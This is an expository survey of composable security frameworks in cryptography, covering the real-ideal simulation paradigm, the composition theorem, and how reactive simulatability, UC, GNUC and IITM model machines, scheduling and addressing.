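# Rival frameworks for composable security in cryptography: reactive simulatability, generalized UC, GNUC, iUC and constructive cryptography

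## What a composable security framework is for

A cryptographic protocol is a set of programs that two or more parties run, exchanging messages, to perform a task in the presence of an adversary, such as agreeing on a secret key or holding a sealed-bid auction. A security proof often covers a single run of the protocol in isolation. In practice, the protocol runs alongside other protocols and other copies of itself, and it passes its outputs to programs its designers never saw. A composable security framework is a mathematical model of interacting machines, with a definition of security strong enough that a protocol that meets it stays secure inside any larger system. Cryptographers have published at least seven such frameworks since 2000. All of them compare the protocol with an imagined trusted machine that performs the task perfectly, but they formalize that comparison differently.

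### Secure alone, broken together

RSA encryption illustrates the problem. A recipient publishes a modulus N, the product of two secret primes, and an exponent, here 3. In textbook RSA, a sender encrypts a number m smaller than N as m³ mod N. Nobody knows an efficient way to take cube roots modulo N without the primes, so one ciphertext protects a randomly chosen m in the weak sense that an eavesdropper cannot recover all of it.

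Now suppose the sender encrypts the same m for three recipients, whose moduli N₁, N₂ and N₃ have no factors in common. The eavesdropper holds three remainders of m³, one for each modulus. The Chinese remainder theorem lets her compute the one number C below N₁N₂N₃ that leaves those remainders. Because m is smaller than each modulus, m³ is also below N₁N₂N₃, so C equals m³ as an ordinary integer. She can then recover m by taking an ordinary cube root, without factoring any of the moduli. For example, with toy moduli 55, 391 and 1189 and the message 20, the ciphertexts are 25, 180 and 866, C is 8000, and its cube root is 20. Hofheinz and Shoup (2011), in *GNUC*, use this attack, which Johan Håstad published in 1988, to show that security is not automatically preserved under composition.

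Two different protocols can also undermine each other's security. Canetti's tutorial *Security and Composition of Cryptographic Protocols* takes a sound key-exchange protocol and adds an instruction to answer "yes" to any message containing the correct key and "no" to any other. The addition is harmless on its own, since an outsider has no realistic chance of guessing the key. But suppose the parties then use the key k as a one-time pad, which combines message and key bit by bit with exclusive or (⊕), to send either "buy" or "sell", coded at equal length. The adversary intercepts the ciphertext c, computes c ⊕ "buy", and submits the result to the key-exchange protocol as a guess. If the message was "buy", the guess equals k and the answer is "yes"; if it was "sell", the answer is "no". Either way, one query reveals the message, and the adversary can then compute the key from the message and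 c. The tutorial notes that some prominent definitions of secure key exchange do not rule out this weakness.

Quantum key distribution, where two parties exchange quantum states to agree on a key, had a similar problem. Early security proofs showed that an eavesdropper who measured her quantum system would learn almost nothing about the key. Portmann and Renner (2014), in *Cryptographic security of quantum key distribution*, recount how König and colleagues found a gap in this criterion about a decade later. The eavesdropper can wait to measure her system until she learns part of the key, for instance because the parties used it to encrypt a message she already knew. For some states that satisfy the criterion, a measurement chosen at that point tells her a good deal about the rest of the key, so the criterion does not guarantee that a key stays secure once it is used.

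The composable approach analyses one protocol by itself, under a definition strong enough that the result still holds in every other setting. For years, cryptographers instead added each newly found danger to the definition of each task. Canetti (2001), in *Universally Composable Security*, objects that such definitions keep growing and still cover only the settings their authors had in mind.

### The real protocol and the ideal one

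The method goes back to work by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson in 1987. It starts with an imagined trusted machine that performs the task correctly, receiving the parties' inputs in private and returning their outputs. This machine, the *ideal functionality* F, is the specification. Perfection is usually unattainable, so F's program also defines what the adversary may learn (such as the length of a message) and what she may influence (such as whether a key exchange finishes).

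The *environment* E is a machine that represents everything outside the protocol, including users, other protocols and other runs of the same protocol. It chooses the parties' inputs, reads their outputs, and exchanges messages with the adversary. It then outputs one bit, its guess about whether it interacted with the real system or the ideal one. In the real system, the parties run the protocol π and an adversary A attacks it. In the ideal system, the parties only relay messages to and from F, and a *simulator* S replaces the adversary. S must produce whatever A would have shown the environment, using only what F discloses to it.

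How close must the two systems be? The *security parameter* k is a number, such as a key length, in which cryptographers measure running times and error probabilities. A function of k is *negligible* if, for every polynomial p, it drops below 1/p(k) once k is large enough; 2⁻ᵏ is negligible and 1/k¹⁰ is not. The protocol π *realizes* F when the following holds:

> For every adversary A there is a simulator S such that, for every environment E, the probability that E outputs 1 when interacting with π and A differs by at most a negligible amount from the probability that it does so when interacting with F and S.

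The simulator is chosen after the adversary but before the environment, so it can depend on the adversary but must work for every environment. Some variants order these choices differently, and they are not always equivalent. The standard definition allows only machines that run in polynomial time, and each framework has its own definition of polynomial time.

If a protocol π realizes an ideal functionality F, an attacker can gain nothing from π that she could not also gain from F, which is designed to allow her little. The same comparison covers correctness, because the environment also sees the outputs.

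An earlier version of the definition let the environment and the adversary exchange information only before and after the run. This is enough if runs never overlap, but Canetti's tutorial gives an example of a zero-knowledge proof that fails when they do. In a zero-knowledge proof, a prover convinces a verifier that she holds a secret without revealing it. Suppose the prover can solve a certain kind of puzzle, but the verifier can neither solve one nor recognise a correct solution. After an ordinary proof, the prover sends the verifier a puzzle, and he replies with an attempted solution and a puzzle of his own. If his solution is right, she reveals her secret; if not, she solves his puzzle for him. In a single run, he learns nothing he could use. In two simultaneous runs, he receives puzzle p₁ in the first and p₂ in the second. He answers p₁ with nonsense and sends p₂ as his own puzzle in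 the first run. The prover solves p₂ for him, he submits her solution in the second run, and she reveals her secret.

Canetti models this kind of attack by letting the environment and the adversary exchange messages at any moment. The simulator therefore has to answer the environment as the run unfolds and cannot rewind it to take back an earlier reply. Rewinding was a standard tool of older proofs, and many protocols that satisfy the older definition do not satisfy this one.

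### A secure channel from a one-time pad

The one-time pad is a good worked example because its security proof relies on no unproven assumptions. The construction comes from Maurer's *Constructive Cryptography* (2012), and Portmann and Renner also work through it.

Alice wants to send Bob an n-bit message m. They share a secret key k of n uniformly random bits, which they use only once, and an authenticated channel, which an eavesdropper, Eve, can read but not change. (In this example, k is the key, not the security parameter.) Alice sends c = m ⊕ k over the channel, and Bob recovers m by computing c ⊕ k.

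The ideal functionality is a secure channel that takes a message m from Alice, delivers it to Bob, and gives Eve only its length n. In the real system, Eve sees a ciphertext. Without a simulator, an environment could easily tell the systems apart, because Eve would receive a string in one and a number in the other. To remove this difference, the simulator receives n from the secure channel, draws n random bits, and presents them as the ciphertext.

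For any message m and any n-bit string c, exactly one key, m ⊕ c, encrypts m to c, and Alice and Bob hold that key with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The real ciphertext is therefore uniformly distributed over all n-bit strings whatever the message, just like the simulator's output. In both systems, the environment picks m, sees m come out at Bob's end, and sees a uniformly random string independent of m at Eve's end. Since the two systems behave identically, even an environment with unlimited computing power can only guess which one it is interacting with. This simulator handles an Eve who only reports what she sees. For any other Eve, the simulator runs her program and gives it the random string.

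The textbook theorem about the one-time pad also shows that message and ciphertext are statistically independent. Maurer argues that defining security with a simulator makes explicit two assumptions that the theorem leaves unstated. The first is that Eve cannot alter the ciphertext. If she can, she can flip chosen bits of the message without knowing it, for example to change the account number in a bank transfer. The second is that the length of the ciphertext reveals nothing about the message. If Alice sends "Yes" or "No" in 8-bit characters, the ciphertext has 24 or 16 bits, which reveals her answer.

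The real-ideal comparison makes both assumptions explicit. Without authentication, the environment can have Eve flip one bit and observe Bob output the wrong message, while the ideal channel still delivers the right one. If the ideal channel hid the length, no simulator could reliably choose between a 24-bit and a 16-bit ciphertext. Reusing the key also fails, because two equal messages then give two equal ciphertexts, and a simulator that receives only lengths cannot determine when to repeat a ciphertext.

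In practice, systems stretch a short key into a long keystream with a pseudorandom generator, a program whose output no efficient test can distinguish from random bits. The simulator stays the same. The two systems are no longer identical, but an efficient environment that told them apart could be used to distinguish the generator's output from random bits, so the difference is negligible.

The definition also rules out the failures described earlier, and a single run is enough to show each one. In the altered key exchange, the environment receives the key as an output of the honest parties, then submits either that key or a fresh random string as a guess. The real protocol always answers correctly, but the simulator has never seen the key, so it is right half the time. Textbook RSA is even easier to reject as a way of hiding everything but a message's length, because the environment chose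 m and can cube it and compare the result with the ciphertext.

### The composition theorem

Let ρ be a larger protocol whose parties call the ideal functionality F, possibly many times, and let π be a protocol that realizes F. We get a new protocol by replacing every call to F in ρ with a call to a separate run of π that shares no state with anything else. By the composition theorem, the new protocol is as secure as ρ, meaning that for every adversary against the new protocol there is an adversary against ρ such that no environment can tell the two systems apart. So if ρ realizes some functionality G, the new protocol does too. A designer can therefore prove a payment protocol secure over ideal secure channels, prove separately that an encryption protocol realizes such a channel, and combine them without a new proof.

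The proof uses the *dummy adversary*, which has no strategy of its own. It delivers the messages the environment tells it to deliver and reports whatever comes back. It is also the hardest adversary to simulate, so a simulator for it is enough. A simulator for any other adversary A can run A and pass A's attack messages to the dummy's simulator. If an environment could notice a difference, then an environment that ran A inside itself could detect the dummy's simulator.

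Let A be an adversary against the composed protocol. Its counterpart against ρ runs A internally, forwards A's messages for ρ, and gives the messages meant for π to the simulator for the dummy adversary. Suppose some environment E could distinguish the composed protocol with A from ρ with this counterpart, and suppose for the moment that ρ calls F only once. A new environment can then run E, A and all of ρ internally, leaving only the subroutine outside. E interacts with the composed protocol if the outside system is π with the dummy adversary, and with ρ if it is F with the simulator. The new environment therefore distinguishes π from F, which contradicts the assumption that π realizes F.

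For t calls, the proof swaps them one at a time, which gives a chain of systems. An environment that distinguishes the first system from the last with advantage ε must distinguish some neighbouring pair with advantage at least ε/t. Since t is at most polynomial in the security parameter, ε/t is non-negligible whenever ε is. More generally, Portmann and Renner state that composing a protocol of error ε with one of error ε′ gives error at most ε + ε′.

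The new environment must be one the framework allows. It must be able to run E, A and ρ on a single machine within its time limit, and to identify which messages belong to the subroutine. Whether it can do this depends on how the framework defines a machine, how machines address each other, and how the framework measures their running time.

### Seven frameworks

Two lines of work reached the theorem in the same year. *Secure Reactive Systems* (Pfitzmann, Schunter and Waidner, 2000), an IBM report dated 2 May, defined security for reactive systems, which take inputs and give outputs throughout a run. A second report five days later, *Composition and Integrity Preservation of Secure Reactive Systems* (Pfitzmann and Waidner, 2000), proved that a secure real subsystem may replace an ideal one. *A Model for Asynchronous Reactive Systems* (Pfitzmann and Waidner, 2000) then gave an asynchronous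 version, in which messages may take any amount of time. The next entry in the Cryptology ePrint Archive is *A unified framework for analyzing security of protocols* (Canetti, 2000), the first version of universal composability (UC). Canetti's tutorial credits Pfitzmann and Waidner with the first proof for a single call to the subroutine, and his own paper with the first proof for an unbounded number of calls.

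Ralf Küsters published the IITM ("inexhaustible interactive Turing machine") model in 2006. Canetti, Yevgeniy Dodis, Rafael Pass and Shabsi Walfish extended UC in 2007. Maurer's constructive cryptography grew out of abstract cryptography, a more general theory that he and Renner introduced in 2011. Jan Camenisch, Stephan Krenn, Küsters and Daniel Rausch introduced iUC, the newest of the seven, in 2019.

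| Framework | Authors | First published | Aim or complaint behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive simulatability | Pfitzmann and colleagues | 2000 | Extend simulation-based security to reactive systems, and link cryptographic proofs to formal proof tools |
| UC | Canetti | 2000 | Specify almost any task in one framework, with security that survives concurrent runs of arbitrary other protocols |
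| IITM | Küsters | 2006 | Prevent incoming messages from using up a machine's running time; leave addressing and corruption to the protocol designer |
| Generalized UC | Canetti, Dodis, Pass, Walfish | 2007 | Cover services, such as a public key registry, that arbitrary other protocols also use |
| GNUC | Hofheinz and Shoup | 2011 | Repair what they saw as problems in the 2005 version of UC with protocol structure, running time and corruption |
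| Constructive cryptography | Maurer | 2012 (abstract cryptography: 2011) | Replace security games, whose adequacy and composability are often unclear, with statements about what a protocol constructs from what |
| iUC | Camenisch, Krenn, Küsters, Rausch | 2019 | Combine the flexibility of the IITM model with ready-made conventions for protocol designers |

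## Reactive simulatability and fixed networks of machines

Birgit Pfitzmann and Michael Waidner, later joined by Michael Backes, developed reactive simulatability, a framework that fixes the whole network before a run starts, with a finite number of machines and a finite number of connection points on each. This makes it easy to specify which machine receives a message and who decides when. They wanted that precision because they hoped to hand large parts of protocol proofs to theorem provers. However, the fixed network makes it awkward to express a protocol with an ever-growing number of participants.

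### From rounds to asynchronous networks

In the first version, from 2000, time passes in rounds. Pfitzmann and colleagues chose this synchronous model because an asynchronous one hides timing channels, in which the timing of an otherwise harmless event leaks a secret. Under their definition, the real and ideal systems must not differ noticeably, even in timing. This requirement was so strict that typical real protocols did not match the obvious ideal system, in which all participants give their inputs at one moment and receive their outputs at another.

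Each round has four subrounds. The protocol machines and the honest users compute in the first, the adversary in the second, the users again in the third, and the adversary again in the fourth. The adversary therefore sees what the protocol machines sent in a round before she sends her own messages for that round. Cryptographers call such an adversary *rushing*. Suppose several parties flip a coin by each announcing a random bit and taking the exclusive or of all the bits. A rushing adversary can wait for the other bits and then choose a corrupted party's bit to fix the result. The protocol would wrongly appear secure in a model where all parties had to send their bits simultaneously.

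Rounds are hard to establish on the Internet, and in December 2000 Pfitzmann and Waidner followed with the asynchronous model, which they applied to secure message transmission. *The Reactive Simulatability (RSIM) Framework for Asynchronous Systems* (Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner, 2004) describes the model in full, and its 2007 version appeared in *Information and Computation*.

### Machines, ports and buffers

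A machine in this framework is a probabilistic automaton. It has a state, and when it receives inputs it moves to a new state and produces outputs, possibly at random. Backes (2003), in *Unifying Simulatability Definitions in Cryptographic Systems under Different Timing Assumptions*, writes it as a tuple:

> M = (name, Ports, States, δ, l, Ini, Fin)

Ports is a finite sequence of connection points, and Ini and Fin are the initial and final states. The transition function δ takes a state and a tuple of inputs and gives a probability distribution over new states and outputs. For each state, the length function l determines how much of the input at each port the machine reads. The machine ignores the rest, which helps keep its running time within a fixed polynomial.

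Cryptographers usually take interactive Turing machines as their basic model. Backes and colleagues use them to define running time but describe systems as automata, because many ideal systems can each be written as a simple, deterministic automaton without keys or ciphertexts, and existing proof tools can work with such automata.

The names of the ports determine the wiring. An output port q! leads to the input port q?, wherever in the network that is. In the asynchronous model, every such connection contains an additional machine, the *buffer*, which holds messages in transit. One machine owns the *clock port* for that buffer, written q◁!, and decides when the buffer releases a message. Suppose that Alice's machine sends m to Bob's machine over the connection q, two older messages are still waiting, and the adversary owns the clock port:

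1. Alice's machine outputs m at q!. The buffer appends it to its list, which now reads (m₁, m₂, m). Bob's machine has received nothing.
2. Alice's machine did not schedule any message, so control passes to the *master scheduler*, the machine that takes over whenever a run would otherwise get stuck. In this example, the adversary also has that role.
3. The adversary outputs the number 3 at q◁!. The buffer removes the third message from its list and delivers it at q?.
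4. Bob's machine becomes active, with m as its input. The older messages m₁ and m₂ stay in the buffer until the adversary schedules them, if she ever does.

Exactly one machine is active at any time. If it schedules several messages, only one is delivered. If it schedules a message that does not exist, the master scheduler becomes active.

The protocol designer chooses who owns each clock port. The adversary normally owns the port for a network connection. For a call to a subroutine on the same computer, the caller can own the port and release its message at once, as in an ordinary procedure call. A separate scheduler can also own the port to guarantee fairness. On a secure channel, the adversary may have to schedule blindly, naming a position in the list without knowing whether any message is there, so she can influence the network's speed without seeing its traffic.

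There are simpler ways to schedule events than with clock ports. In the general theory of probabilistic automata, a scheduler with full information about the system picks the next event, but such a scheduler would also know the secret keys. Cryptographers instead tend to let the adversary schedule everything, using only what she could realistically know. Backes points out that when a proof splits one machine into two, this adversary can delay messages between the halves, which produces schedules that the original system never had. Giving the halves the clock ports for the connections between them prevents this.

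### Honest users and the definition of security

The protocol is a *structure* (M, S), where M is a set of machines and S is a subset of their free ports (those that lead to no other machine in M). The ports in S are the *service ports*, where users interact with the protocol, for example by entering "send m to Bob" or "pay amount x". The remaining free ports are for the adversary.

Two more machines complete the network. H stands for all the honest users together and may connect to the protocol only at the service ports. The adversary A connects to the other free ports. H and A can also communicate directly, since in practice an attacker may persuade a user to sign a text the attacker chose. H has roughly the role of Canetti's environment. Pfitzmann and colleagues keep it separate from the protocol machines because users may follow any strategy, while those machines have prescribed programs.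 They keep it separate from the adversary because users have secrets, and the definition has to express that the adversary learns these only if the specification allows it or the users reveal them.

Corrupting a machine removes it from M and gives its connections to the adversary. A *system* is therefore a set of structures, one for each possible set of uncorrupted machines. For example, a protocol for three parties that tolerates the corruption of any one of them has four structures, one with all three machines and three with two machines each. This is the static case, in which the adversary chooses which machines to corrupt before the run. The asynchronous model also covers adversaries who choose during the run.

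The ideal system usually has a single machine in each structure, the *trusted host*, which is this framework's name for an ideal functionality. The real system is as secure as the ideal one under the following condition:

> For every structure of the real system, every user H and every adversary A, there is an adversary A′ on the corresponding ideal structure such that H's view in the real system is indistinguishable from its view in the ideal one.

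The view of H consists of its inputs, outputs and internal states during the run. Two views are indistinguishable if no probabilistic polynomial-time algorithm that reads one of them can tell, with more than negligible advantage, which system it came from. In Canetti's framework, the environment gives the verdict itself, but this difference is small because H could run the distinguishing algorithm and record the answer in its own view. The order of the quantifiers matters more. Here A′ may depend on H, while *universal* simulatability, like Canetti's definition, requires one A′ for every H. *Blackbox* simulatability is stricter still and requires a fixed simulator that uses A only as a subroutine.

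### Composition, and rounds inside an asynchronous network

When a real protocol replaces a trusted host inside a larger system, the composition proof again combines the rest of that system into one machine, the user H. A lemma shows that combining machines does not change any machine's view. Because the network is fixed and its ports are named, this regrouping only changes where the boundaries between machines are drawn.

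A designer can repeat the step for a second and a third trusted host, but not automatically for a number that grows with the security parameter k, because each replacement may produce a slower adversary. If each one squared the adversary's running time, ten replacements would still leave it polynomial, but k replacements would not. Backes's lecture slides *Secure Reactive Systems, Day 2* (2006) therefore describe the theorems of 2000 and 2001 as covering a constant number of protocols, identical or different. Canetti's theorem covered polynomially many copies of one protocol, and in 2003 Backes conceded that it was more general. *A General Composition Theorem for Secure Reactive Systems* (Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner, 2004) extended the result to polynomially many protocols that may differ from one another.

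Other theorems carry individual properties from the ideal system to the real one. Pfitzmann and Waidner proved this for integrity properties, such as the requirement that Bob never accepts a message as Alice's unless she sent it. Backes and Pfitzmann (2005) did the same for non-interference, which means that no information flows between parts of a system that should stay separate. Similar results exist for liveness properties, such as the requirement that every message eventually arrives. A proof tool can therefore check a property on the trusted host, and the property then holds for the real protocol except with negligible probability.

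Having both a synchronous and an asynchronous model meant proving every such theorem twice, which Backes called "not nice". Pfitzmann and colleagues had argued in 2000 that neither kind of model included the other, but Backes showed that, for simulatability, the synchronous model is a special case of the asynchronous one. His embedding turns each synchronous system into an asynchronous one, and one synchronous system is as secure as another exactly when the same is true of their asynchronous versions.

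The equivalence has to hold in both directions for theorems to carry over. Suppose the transitivity of "as secure as" has been proved only in the asynchronous model, and that P, Q and R are synchronous systems, with P as secure as Q and Q as secure as R. By the forward direction, the same relations hold between their images in the asynchronous model. The image of P is then as secure as the image of R by transitivity, and the backward direction implies that P is as secure as R. Backes found the backward direction difficult because it requires at least partly reversing the embedding, which distributed scheduling complicates. In the extended version, Backes (2007) recommends developing the theory only for the asynchronous model and keeping the synchronous one as a convenient way to write down protocols that need time guarantees, such as Kerberos, a widely used authentication protocol.

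### A cryptographic library for symbolic proofs

The framework's main application was to a problem in automated protocol verification. Most proof tools of the time used some variant of the Dolev-Yao model, in which messages are symbolic terms. Encryption is an operator E, decryption is an operator D, and the rule D(E(m)) = m is the only way to get m out of E(m). The tools assume that an attacker knows nothing about a term she cannot derive by such rules. Real ciphertexts are bitstrings, and the security definitions for real encryption do not imply that this assumption holds. Nobody had broken a symbolically proven protocol that used standard, provably secure encryption, but researchers could construct artificial counterexamples. Martín Abadi and Phillip Rogaway had justified the symbolic approach for attackers who only listen, but most attacks on protocols involve altering or reusing messages.

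*A Composable Cryptographic Library with Nested Operations* (Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner, 2008) describes a library, first published in 2003, that closes much of this gap. A protocol that uses the library issues commands such as "encrypt" or "sign" and receives *handles*, which are local names for the results, instead of ciphertexts or terms. In the ideal library, a handle points to a database entry that records a type, such as "signature", and pointers to the arguments, such as a key and a message. In the real library, the same handle points to a bitstring that an actual cryptographic algorithm produced. The protocol receives only handles in both cases, so the real-ideal comparison applies.

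Suppose Alice signs a message m together with a random number, encrypts the result for Bob, and sends it over an insecure channel. In the ideal library, the adversary gets a handle to the ciphertext entry, but can get a handle to its contents only if the adversary also has a handle to Bob's secret key, so m stays secret. Earlier ideal functionalities for signatures could not support this argument, because they passed every signed message to the adversary immediately. The library's main advance was that a signature could be put inside an encryption, and the encryption inside something else.

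Backes and colleagues proved that the real library is as secure as the ideal one under blackbox simulatability, against active attackers and inside arbitrary surrounding protocols. To do so, they had to weaken the Dolev-Yao model. Encrypting the same message twice gives two different entries, because secure encryption is randomized. The adversary learns the length of an encrypted message, and a signature may reveal how many messages its owner has signed before. The ideal library also explicitly bounds message lengths and the number of inputs it accepts.

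A more serious restriction is that participants cannot simply send each other secret keys. The simulator often has to give the adversary a ciphertext without having the message. If the key later became public, that ciphertext would have to decrypt to the right message, but the simulator could no longer change it.

The proof runs the two libraries side by side and shows that each step leaves them in matching states, except in "error sets" of runs where, for example, the adversary has forged a signature. Separate arguments show that an adversary who did this could break the underlying cryptography. Backes and colleagues wrote the proof by hand because no tool could handle it, and they found errors of their own along the way. They advise readers not to trust an idealization if its designers have only defined a simulator. One of the cases they cite as a warning is a published key-exchange functionality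 that later turned out to be impossible to realize.

One of the first two cryptographically sound proofs of the Needham-Schroeder-Lowe protocol, a standard test case in which two parties authenticate each other using public keys, used the library. Proofs of other known protocols followed, as did extensions of the library to symmetric encryption and authentication. But Backes and colleagues also showed that the usual symbolic treatments of hash functions and exclusive-or are not cryptographically sound in general. The library therefore justifies a modified Dolev-Yao model for a particular set of operations, and the tools' original assumptions remain unproven beyond that.

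### Unbounded numbers of parties and concrete protocols

Hofheinz and Shoup object that the plain framework cannot handle an unbounded number of parties. If a server opens a new session for every client who contacts it, the designer of a fixed network must either set the number of session machines in advance or write one machine that tracks all the sessions internally. The second option works, but the composition theorem then cannot replace the sessions one by one, because they are not separate machines.

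Extensions from 2004 allow the number of parties to vary. Hofheinz and Shoup call these extensions "rather formalistic", and in 2012 they knew of no cryptographic protocol that anyone had modelled or analysed with them. So the extensions resolve the objection about what the framework can express, but not the one about whether it is practical to use.

Hofheinz and Shoup also remark that researchers had used the framework mainly to justify symbolic proofs, and less to analyse concrete protocols. The exceptions include work on secure message transmission and *Provably Secure Certified Mail* (Pfitzmann, Schunter and Waidner, 2000), which treats protocols that exchange a message for a receipt so that neither side can cheat the other. But these examples come from the framework's own designers, and the proof of Needham-Schroeder-Lowe depends on the library. The remark is therefore accurate, but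 it is a criticism only for readers who wanted a general framework for designing protocols. Pfitzmann and Waidner had aimed from the start to connect cryptography with formal proof tools, and they achieved that.

In 2003, Backes described the reactive simulatability models and Canetti's as the two that stood out as standards for protocol analysis. Work on reactive simulatability continued for some years, and Dennis Hofheinz and Ralf Küsters both co-wrote *Conditional Reactive Simulatability* (Backes, Dürmuth and colleagues, 2008). Küsters's IITM model and Hofheinz and Shoup's GNUC dropped the fixed network and allowed machines to be created during a run.

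## Machines created during a run: UC, GNUC, IITM and iUC

In UC, GNUC, IITM and iUC, new machines can be created during a run, for instance one for each client who contacts a server. Each *machine instance* is a running copy of a program with its own state. Because the network is not fixed in advance, a framework needs rules for which program a new instance runs and which instance receives a message when many run the same program. Most of these rules use two labels: a *party identifier* (PID), which names a participant such as Bob, and a *session identifier* (SID), which names one run of a protocol.

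It is easiest to compare the rules on a single event. Camenisch, Krenn and colleagues, in *iUC*, analyse a key exchange from the ISO/IEC 9798-3 standard, in which Alice and Bob both know a generator g of a large cyclic group:

1. Alice picks a random number x and sends her name and gˣ.
2. Bob picks a random number y and replies with his name, gʸ, and his signature on (gˣ, gʸ, Alice).
3. Alice sends her signature on (gʸ, gˣ, Bob).

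Both can then compute the session key gˣʸ. Suppose the first message has just reached Bob, so his key-exchange machine needs a signature. A separate machine, which does not exist yet, handles signing. The designer separated it so that the proof can use an ideal signature functionality and later replace it with a real signature scheme.

### UC: the caller supplies the program

In the 2018 version of his paper, Canetti first presents UC in a simplified form, with a fixed set of machines and connections, and then extends it to systems that grow during a run. A machine in the full model is an interactive Turing machine, an ordinary Turing machine with extra tapes for communication. One of them, the read-only identity tape, holds the machine's program code and a string called its identity, which together form the *extended identity*. Three more tapes receive messages: one for inputs from callers,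 one for outputs from subroutines, and a "backdoor" tape for messages from the adversary.

To send anything, a machine prepares a tuple on its outgoing tape and executes an *external-write* instruction:

> (f, M′, t, r, M, m)

M is the sender's extended identity, M′ is the recipient's, t is the tape to write on, and m is the message. The bit r determines whether the recipient learns who sent the message, and f determines whether the write may create a new machine. Bob's request proceeds as follows:

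1. Bob's key-exchange machine sets f to 1. For M′, it gives the complete code of the signature program and an identity string, and for t, the input tape. The message m is "sign (gˣ, gʸ, Alice)".
2. The *control function*, a rule that covers every external write in the system, allows or disallows the instruction. If it disallows it, the first machine of the run, which is the environment, becomes active instead.
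3. If the control function allows the write, and no machine has the extended identity M′, a new one starts with that code, that identity and fresh random bits.
4. The new machine finds the request on its input tape and becomes active. It later writes the signature on the subroutine-output tape of Bob's key-exchange machine.

A second request to the same M′ reaches the same machine. A write creates a machine only if its extended identity is unused, so no two machines in a run can share both code and identity.

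A caller that does not know the recipient's full code can set f to 0 and replace M′ with a condition, such as "the identity string is Bob-signature". The message goes to the oldest machine that meets the condition. If no machine meets it, the message is lost and the environment becomes active.

The control function can also rewrite instructions. When one protocol replaces another, a message addressed to a machine running one program may have to reach a machine running a different one, and the reply must appear to come from the original addressee. Canetti therefore lets the control function change the addresses in transit, although the systems in his paper do this only in a few narrowly defined cases.

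The basic model puts few restrictions on which machines can call each other. Two machines can be subroutines of each other, a machine can be its own subroutine, and several callers can share one subroutine. The composition theorem adds restrictions. According to Camenisch and colleagues, the designer's duties in UC include making protocols register every new instance with a directory machine and making them "subroutine respecting", which keeps their sessions separate.

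### GNUC: the identity determines the program

Hofheinz and Shoup object that in the 2005 version of UC, a machine's identity revealed neither its program nor its callers. A caller, a subroutine, the environment or the adversary could choose the program by being the first to send the machine a message. Hofheinz and Shoup base their claim that the 2005 composition theorem is false on this gap. In GNUC, a machine's identity determines both its program and its place in the hierarchy of calls.

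A GNUC system has a *library*, which is a finite table of program names and their code, and a *name map*, which computes a program name from a machine's identity. The identity consists of a PID and an SID, and the SID is a path. Written like a file path, the SID of Bob's key-exchange machine might be

> /ke(Alice, Bob, 1)

where "ke" is the program name, and the parentheses contain a session parameter that distinguishes this run from others. When the machine needs a signature, it sends its request to the machine with PID Bob and SID

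> /ke(Alice, Bob, 1)/sig(Bob)

Each machine's program runs inside a *sandbox*, a wrapper that enforces the framework's rules. Here the sandbox checks that the new address has the caller's PID and extends the caller's path by exactly one step, and that the key-exchange program has declared "sig" as a subroutine. The name map then extracts "sig" from the end of the path, the library supplies the code, and a new machine starts with an empty state. Bob's key-exchange machine is the new machine's only caller for the rest of the run.

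If the signature service is an ideal functionality, the new machine is only a relay. It passes the request to an *ideal machine* with the same SID, which may communicate with every party's relay for that session. To check the signature, Alice's key-exchange machine calls its own relay, which has her PID and the same path. The ideal machine may only send messages to relays that have already sent it one, so it cannot contact Alice's relay first.

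The same rule applies to communication channels, so the receiver must open a channel before a message can arrive. In the 2005 version of UC, a sender could create the receiving party just by sending it a message. Hofheinz and Shoup concede that this is sometimes convenient or even necessary, but they argue that it complicates the model and makes denial-of-service attacks easier, because a stranger could force the receiver to start complicated protocols unrelated to anything it wants to compute.

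Other rules keep the calls in the shape of a tree. An ordinary protocol machine can send messages only to its caller, its subroutines, its ideal machine and the adversary. The adversary can send messages only to protocol machines that have already sent it one, so it never creates a protocol machine. The programs' declarations form a *call graph*, with an arrow from each program name to the subroutines it may call. This graph must have a single starting point and no cycles, so a program cannot call itself, even through other programs. The number of machines is still unlimited, because PIDs and session parameters can vary without bound.

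This structure simplifies composition. To replace the ideal signature functionality with a real scheme, the designer changes the entries under "sig" in the library before the run starts. In the composition proof, a simulator must determine which messages belong to the replaced subroutine, and it can read this from each machine's path.

The sandbox also helps in the step of the proof where a new environment runs the whole surrounding protocol internally. This environment calls the signature machine directly, whereas in the full system the key-exchange machine calls it. A program that detected the change could behave differently and invalidate the argument. The sandbox therefore replaces the environment's address with that of the machine one step up the path, so the program cannot distinguish the two callers.

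### IITM: each copy checks the address

Canetti tries to specify his model completely and picks a default even for details that do not seem to matter. The IITM model, which Küsters later revised with Max Tuengerthal and Daniel Rausch, leaves such details open, including what a party or a session is.

Its machines are connected by named tapes, much like the ports in reactive simulatability. If one program has an output tape called "sign" and another has an input tape called "sign", the first can send messages to the second. At most two programs in a system may have a tape with a given name, so the wiring between programs is fixed. The number of copies is not. An exclamation mark in front of a program, which Küsters calls the *bang* operator, allows an unlimited number of copies during a run. A system for the key exchange could be

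> !KE | !SIG

Every copy of SIG has an input tape called "sign", so the tape name alone does not determine which copy should receive Bob's request. Each copy therefore has two modes. In *CheckAddress* mode, it examines the message and either accepts or rejects it. In *Compute* mode, it does its actual work. Suppose that the designer has chosen to label signature requests with the owner of the key, and that copies for Carol and Dave already exist:

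1. Bob's key-exchange machine writes "Bob: sign (gˣ, gʸ, Alice)" on the tape "sign".
2. Carol's copy, the oldest, runs in CheckAddress mode and rejects the message because it has stored the label "Carol". Dave's copy then rejects it too.
3. Since no existing copy accepts, a new one starts with fresh random bits and runs in CheckAddress mode. It has no label yet, so it accepts.
4. The new copy switches to Compute mode, stores the label "Bob", and returns a signature to Bob's key-exchange machine.

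If the new copy had also rejected the message, both would have disappeared and control would have passed to the environment. The check must be deterministic and run in time polynomial in the length of the message, the copy's current state and the security parameter.

With the label "Bob", one copy serves all of Bob's sessions, whereas a label like "Bob, 17" would give each session its own copy. The choice affects only the designer's own programs, because the model has no built-in notion of an SID.

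Two composition theorems cover these systems. The first lets a designer replace a fixed number of protocols that connect to the rest of the system through their input and output tapes, and it makes no reference to sessions. Under the second, if one session of a protocol realizes one session of an ideal functionality, then any number of separate sessions realize the same number of ideal ones. The second theorem does not apply to sessions that share state, but a designer can analyse all of them as one large protocol and then use the first.

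In 2012, Hofheinz and Shoup objected that the IITM model did not directly support protocols with an unbounded number of parties, and that adding this support would take considerable work on conventions and theorems. The bang operator already supplied unlimited copies of a machine, so the model mainly lacked a convention for which copies made up a party, and each designer had to decide this separately. In 2019, Camenisch and colleagues agreed that the lack of conventions made the model hard to use, and designed iUC to provide them.

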